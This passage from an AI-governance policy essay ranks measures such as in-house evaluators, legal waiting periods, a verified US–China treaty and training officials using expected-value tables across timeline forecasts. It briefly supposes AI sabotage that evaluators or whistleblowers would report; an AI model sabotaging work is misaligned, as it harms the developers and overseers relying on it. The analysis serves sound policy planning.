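|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause by government order | within weeks, on doubtful legal grounds | more urgent, especially with a prepared legal basis |
| Company's own waiting period | now | more urgent, but buys weeks |
| Verified compute disclosures | mid-2027, if companies volunteer | more urgent, since most other limits depend on them |
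| Cap and waiting period in state law | April 2027 | more urgent and only just achievable |
| Limits on rented chips | already in force | more valuable than on a long timeline |
| US–China incident channel | already announced | more urgent, and cheap to improve |
| Cap on risk judged by independent assessors | several years | less achievable |
| Verified US–China limits on research | around the end of 2030 | more valuable but much less achievable |

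A treaty that takes four years from January 2027 would be ready at the end of 2030. It has a 15 percent chance of being in force before a superhuman AI researcher arrives under the early forecast, compared with 65 percent under the late forecast. Delaying that arrival by one year would raise the early-forecast chance only to about 20 percent. A three-year delay would raise it to 45 percent, because the treaty would then also be in time for an AI researcher that would otherwise have arrived in 2028.

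Domestic measures that delay automated AI research by a few months therefore can't secure the treaty by themselves, but they could give legislators time to pass a stronger cap, which might add another year. A funder who wants the treaty but accepts the early forecast should pay first for compute auditors, who could make a cap enforceable in 2027 and would know how to check a foreign data centre if negotiations succeeded.

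## Ranking the measures, with a worked example

Most organisations are unsure when takeoff will come and have to choose among measures that have much less in common than compute auditors and a treaty. The rule from the beginning still works if it includes the chance that a measure takes effect in time:

V(m) = Σ P(s) × F(m, s) × D(m, s)

F(m, s) × D(m, s) replaces the earlier Δ(m, s). F is the chance that the measure is in force in time, and D is how many percentage points it then takes off the chance of a disaster.

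### Scoring four measures

Suppose that each of four measures would use an organisation's whole budget of twelve staff-years. In the three scenarios, AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, between 2028 and 2031, or later. All the inputs are illustrative, and an organisation should substitute its own. Each cell is the chance that the measure is in force multiplied by its effect if it is.

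| Measure | By end of 2027 | 2028–2031 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside developers | 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| Legal waiting period | 0.2 × 2 = 0.40 | 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| Verified treaty | 0.02 × 4 = 0.08 | 0.3 × 3 = 0.90 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.20 |
| Training officials | 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 |

Evaluators are quick to put in place, but ordinary audits could do much of their work later. A treaty has the largest effect in every scenario and almost no chance of being ready by the end of 2027. Newly trained officials would achieve little in 2027 and much more after several years in their jobs. The effects are averages over rapid and slow takeoffs.

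The next step is to multiply each cell by the probability of its scenario and add up the row. The table shows the totals for two forecasts. The first gives the scenarios probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the second gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Measure | First forecast | Second forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 0.210 + 0.216 + 0.081 = 0.507 | 0.420 + 0.162 + 0.027 = 0.609 |
| Waiting period | 0.120 + 0.288 + 0.105 = 0.513 | 0.240 + 0.216 + 0.035 = 0.491 |
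| Treaty | 0.024 + 0.360 + 0.360 = 0.744 | 0.048 + 0.270 + 0.120 = 0.438 |
| Training | 0.003 + 0.160 + 0.270 = 0.433 | 0.006 + 0.120 + 0.090 = 0.216 |

The treaty ranks first under the first forecast and third under the second, where evaluators rank first. The second forecast resembles the AI Futures Project's view in November, when Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

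### Why the order changes

The measures are the same in both columns, but the second forecast moves 30 percentage points of probability into the first scenario, 10 from the second and 20 from the third. Evaluators gain 0.102 because they do best in the first scenario. The treaty loses 0.306 because it gets most of its value from the other two. The waiting period loses only 0.022 because its value is spread fairly evenly across the three.

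If the forecast moves steadily from the first set of probabilities to the second, evaluators rank above the treaty once the chance of automation by the end of 2027 reaches about 47 percent. Mowshowitz's estimate, somewhat below 50 percent, is close to that point, so people who share it probably can't choose between the two measures on the forecast alone.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), advises planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios and to spend less time debating precise probabilities. That is sensible advice for anyone whose estimate is well away from 47 percent, because at 10 or 80 percent an error of ten points would not change which measure comes first.

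An organisation that trusts no forecast could look for measures that do reasonably well in every scenario. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness Robust Policy Options for Europe* picks twenty policy options this way, testing each against five AI scenarios and rating its urgency, political tractability and difficulty. In the example, this approach favours the waiting period, whose worst-case value is 0.35, compared with 0.27 for evaluators, 0.08 for the treaty and 0.01 for training. But the waiting period doesn't rank first under either forecast, so choosing it for its worst case gives up some expected value.

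### How far to trust the treaty's lead

HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, asks analysts to calculate switching values. A switching value is how far an input must change before the preferred option stops being the best. Under the first forecast, the treaty loses its lead if all three of its chances are about 31 percent lower than in the table. If they are halved, its score falls to 0.372 and it comes last.

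Errors of that size are quite likely. The Treasury warns that people systematically underestimate how long projects take and overestimate their benefits, and it tells them to correct for this using the average error in their own past forecasts. Applying the same correction to every chance would not change the ranking, but measures that need many parties to agree probably deserve a larger correction.

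Preparation works in the other direction. Suppose that drafting the terms, testing inspection methods and counting chips raise the treaty's chance of being in force in the first scenario from 0.02 to 0.15. That cell rises from 0.08 to 0.60, and the score under the second forecast becomes

0.6 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 1.20 = 0.36 + 0.27 + 0.12 = 0.75

The treaty then ranks above the evaluators again, even though automation by the end of 2027 is still the most likely scenario. It would do so at any chance above about 9 percent.

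Whether preparation can achieve this depends on whether both governments become willing, which the organisation does not control. The chance of 0.15 could come from a 20 percent chance that they become willing during 2027, perhaps after a frightening incident, and a 75 percent chance that a well-prepared treaty could then take effect in time. Without preparation, the second figure might be 10 percent, which gives the original 0.02. If the chance that both governments become willing is below about 12 percent, evaluators stay ahead under the second forecast even with preparation. Even 75 percent looks optimistic for a treaty that would normally take four years, so this result is a better argument for preparing a treaty than for relying entirely on one.

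### Unequal costs

When costs differ, the organisation should compare value per staff-year. Suppose the evaluators need three staff-years, the waiting period and the training six each, and the treaty twelve. Under the first forecast, the treaty drops from first to last:

| Measure | Score | Staff-years | Score per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 0.507 | 3 | 0.169 |
| Waiting period | 0.513 | 6 | 0.086 |
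| Training | 0.433 | 6 | 0.072 |
| Treaty | 0.744 | 12 | 0.062 |

Evaluators and the waiting period together score 1.02 and leave three staff-years over, while the treaty alone uses all twelve and scores 0.744.

Ranking by ratio can lead to the wrong choice when the budget is small and measures cannot be adopted in part. With a budget of six staff-years, the evaluators have the best ratio, but they use only three, and the remaining three are too few for any other measure on the list. The waiting period uses all six and scores slightly more.

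Staff time is also only part of the cost. HM Treasury's method counts costs to the whole of society, and a waiting period that takes six staff-years to win might delay useful products for millions of people. The organisation can subtract this harm from the measure's effect if it can express both in the same unit. Otherwise it should report the harm beside the score. The Treasury likewise treats a numerical ranking as a first step, because some costs and benefits are never quantified.

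### Measures that depend on each other

A waiting period achieves more if evaluators are already inside the company and can use the time to test the new model. Suppose it has only half its effect without them, so that it scores 0.257 on its own under the first forecast. If the organisation secures both measures and their chances are independent, the waiting period scores 0.475 and the pair scores 0.98. Evaluators therefore add about 0.73 to a programme that already includes the waiting period, compared with 0.507 by themselves. For this reason, the ranking should score packages as well as single measures.

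Some measures are valuable mainly because others need them. Trained officials, for example, could become treaty inspectors. If training raised the treaty's chance by ten percentage points in each of the two later scenarios, it would add 0.4 × 0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.18 to training's score under the first forecast. The score would rise from 0.433 to 0.613, moving training from last place to second. The organisation must then leave those ten points out of the treaty's own score, or it will count them twice. CFG deals with this by treating six cross-cutting actions as prerequisites, separate from the options they support.

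Measures can also overlap. If an evaluator and a whistleblower would both have reported the same act of sabotage, adding their separate scores counts its prevention twice, so the total is too high.

### Diminishing returns

Each score so far is for an organisation that puts all its staff into one measure. But the first few people on a project usually achieve more than the last few. Suppose the first three staff-years on any measure produce 50 percent of its full score, the next three 25 percent, the next three 15 percent and the last three 10 percent.

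| Measure | First forecast: first 3 staff-years | Next 3 | Second forecast: first 3 staff-years | Next 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Waiting period | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Treaty | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Training | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The organisation should allocate each block of three staff-years where it adds most. Under the first forecast, each measure gets one block and the total is about 1.10, compared with 0.744 if everything goes into the treaty. Under the second forecast, evaluators get two blocks, the waiting period and the treaty get one each, and the total is 0.92. Two people who disagree sharply about timelines would therefore use nine of the twelve staff-years the same way.

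This works only if a small effort achieves something. Three staff-years might be enough to draft a contract for evaluators, but too few to get either government's attention for a treaty. If the treaty needs at least six staff-years to have any effect, the organisation should compare a block of six for the treaty with two blocks of three elsewhere. An organisation that joins a crowded field also starts further down the table.

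### Start now, prepare or defer

Work on a high-scoring measure may not need to start today. To decide when to start, the organisation should ask how much it would lose by waiting a year. The next table uses illustrative chances for work that starts a year from now.

| Measure | Chances if work starts now | If it starts in a year | Loss, first forecast | Loss, second forecast | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
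| Evaluators | 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0.85, 0.9 | 0.222 | 0.429 | start now |
| Waiting period | 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 | 0, 0.45, 0.7 | 0.192 | 0.294 | start now |
| Treaty | 0.02, 0.3, 0.6 | 0, 0.2, 0.55 | 0.174 | 0.148 | prepare |
| Training | 0.05, 0.5, 0.9 | 0, 0.35, 0.9 | 0.051 | 0.042 | defer |

Here the two forecasts give the same order but different scores. Evaluators and the waiting period lose the most from delay, so the organisation should approach companies and find a sponsor for a bill now. The treaty also loses a good deal, but a small organisation can't make two governments negotiate. It can write the terms and help develop the inspections, so the treaty belongs under "prepare."

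Delaying training by a year loses very little. If new money will arrive next year, the organisation can fund it then and give this year's last three staff-years to the evaluators, even under the first forecast. If no new money is coming, the organisation should follow the scores in the previous table. It should also set a date to reconsider any measure it defers, because deferring a measure without a date amounts to dropping it.

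The same question helps sort measures outside the example. Whistleblower protection and voluntary compute disclosures belong under "start now," since both need few resources and are less useful if they come after automation. A standby power to halt training belongs under "prepare." A cap on risk, as judged by independent assessors, can mostly wait until someone can measure that risk.

### Common errors

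Planning only for the median date is probably the most common mistake. In Coefficient Giving's example of the master's degree, starting work in 2027 gives seven years of impact if transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033. Starting in 2029 with the degree gives five years at 1.4 times the impact, which is also seven. The two options no longer tie once the calculation includes other arrival dates. In the worked example, the median of the second forecast falls before the end of 2027. Someone who planned for that scenario alone would give the treaty 0.08 and dismiss it, although its full score is 0.438. A plan that names one year and gives no probability for any other is a sign of this mistake.

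People count urgency twice when they raise a measure's score for the same reason in two places. The evaluators' effect is already larger in the first scenario than in the later ones, partly because so few other people would be working on the problem. If the organisation also applied Levin's threefold weight for early work, the evaluators' score under the first forecast would rise to 0.927, moving them from third place to first. To catch this, the organisation should explain each adjustment in one sentence and check whether any reason appears twice.

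If we ignore lead time by setting every chance to 1, the treaty's score rises from 3.0 under the first forecast to 3.5 under the second. The treaty has the largest effect in the first scenario, so it looks more valuable as the deadline gets closer. With lead time included, its score falls from 0.744 to 0.438. When a slow measure seems to improve as timelines shorten, somebody has probably left out the time needed to put it in place.

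An analyst can also easily adjust the effects until the favoured measure wins. Under the first forecast, the waiting period scores 0.006 higher than the evaluators. Raising the evaluators' effect in the first scenario from 1 to 1.03 would reverse that, and nobody can estimate such an effect to within 3 percent, so differences in the third decimal place should count as ties. Warning signs of adjustment include a tiny winning margin and inputs that changed after someone saw the scores. One safeguard is for one person to estimate the effects and another the probabilities, and for both to be recorded before anyone multiplies them.

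The last error is having no plan in case the expected date passes. The signs are easy to find in a budget: every contract ends in December 2027, no one is responsible for 2028, and the published case for the programme depends on the deadline. The programme then starts 2028 looking for money, with a damaged reputation.

### A plan for 2027 and for later

Mowshowitz's test requires a plan to work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later, which guards against overconfidence in either an early or a late date.

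The treaty alone would fail the first half, and so would training alone. Evaluators on one-year contracts pass the first half but fail the second, which could be fixed with a renewal clause and a plan to turn them into a permanent audit body. The waiting period does only moderately well in the first half because it has a one in five chance of being in force. It passes the second half if the law can be extended past its expiry date. The measures pass more easily together than any of them does alone. Evaluators contribute the most in 2027, and preparing for the treaty keeps a larger option open for later.

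A measure can pass the test, or even rank first, and still reduce the risk too little. Even if all four measures received full funding and their effects added up, they would cut the chance of a disaster by only about 1.2 percentage points in the first scenario. Mowshowitz writes that he has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027, and concludes that "we need more time." That is a reason to look for stronger ways to slow development, including some that a ranking might leave out because they seem politically impossible today.

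The organisation can write the fallback now by removing the first scenario and recalculating. If 2027 passes without automated research, the first forecast becomes 57 percent for 2028–2031 and 43 percent for later, and the second becomes 75 percent and 25 percent, respectively.

| Measure | First forecast after 2027 | Second forecast after 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Waiting period | 0.56 | 0.63 |
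| Treaty | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| Training | 0.61 | 0.53 |

The treaty now ranks first and the evaluators last under both forecasts, so an organisation that favoured evaluators in 2027 should expect to move most of its staff. The table shows the treaty's chances if work on it began in 2027. Someone who did not prepare because the end seemed near would start 2028 with worse options.

### When to review the ranking

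The organisation should review its ranking every three months, because timeline forecasts have moved in both directions over the past year. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. Its forecasters then moved their dates earlier throughout 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues tentatively planned quarterly updates to their own forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI emerges in the late 2020s.

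Some events should bring the review forward to within two weeks, such as a legislature rejecting the waiting period or a company ending its evaluators' access. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make anyone question a long timeline: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. An organisation whose estimate is near the 47 percent threshold should also hold a review whenever the estimate crosses it.

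At each review, the organisation should first compare its old inputs with what happened, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did with the predictions in *AI 2027*. If it had expected a signed contract by March and has only had two meetings, it should lower the probability for that measure and consider whether it was also too optimistic about the others. It should then update the remaining probabilities, followed by the effects, and write down a reason for each change before calculating the scores.

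Moving people to the measure that now scores highest is not always worthwhile. Suppose that changing projects wastes two months of a team's year, because staff have to learn a new subject and find new contacts. The new project then has to score at least 20 percent more than the old one to justify the move. If a team working on the treaty came to accept the second forecast, it should switch to evaluators, which score 39 percent more. A team working on evaluators under the first forecast should stay there, because the waiting period scores only about 1 percent more.
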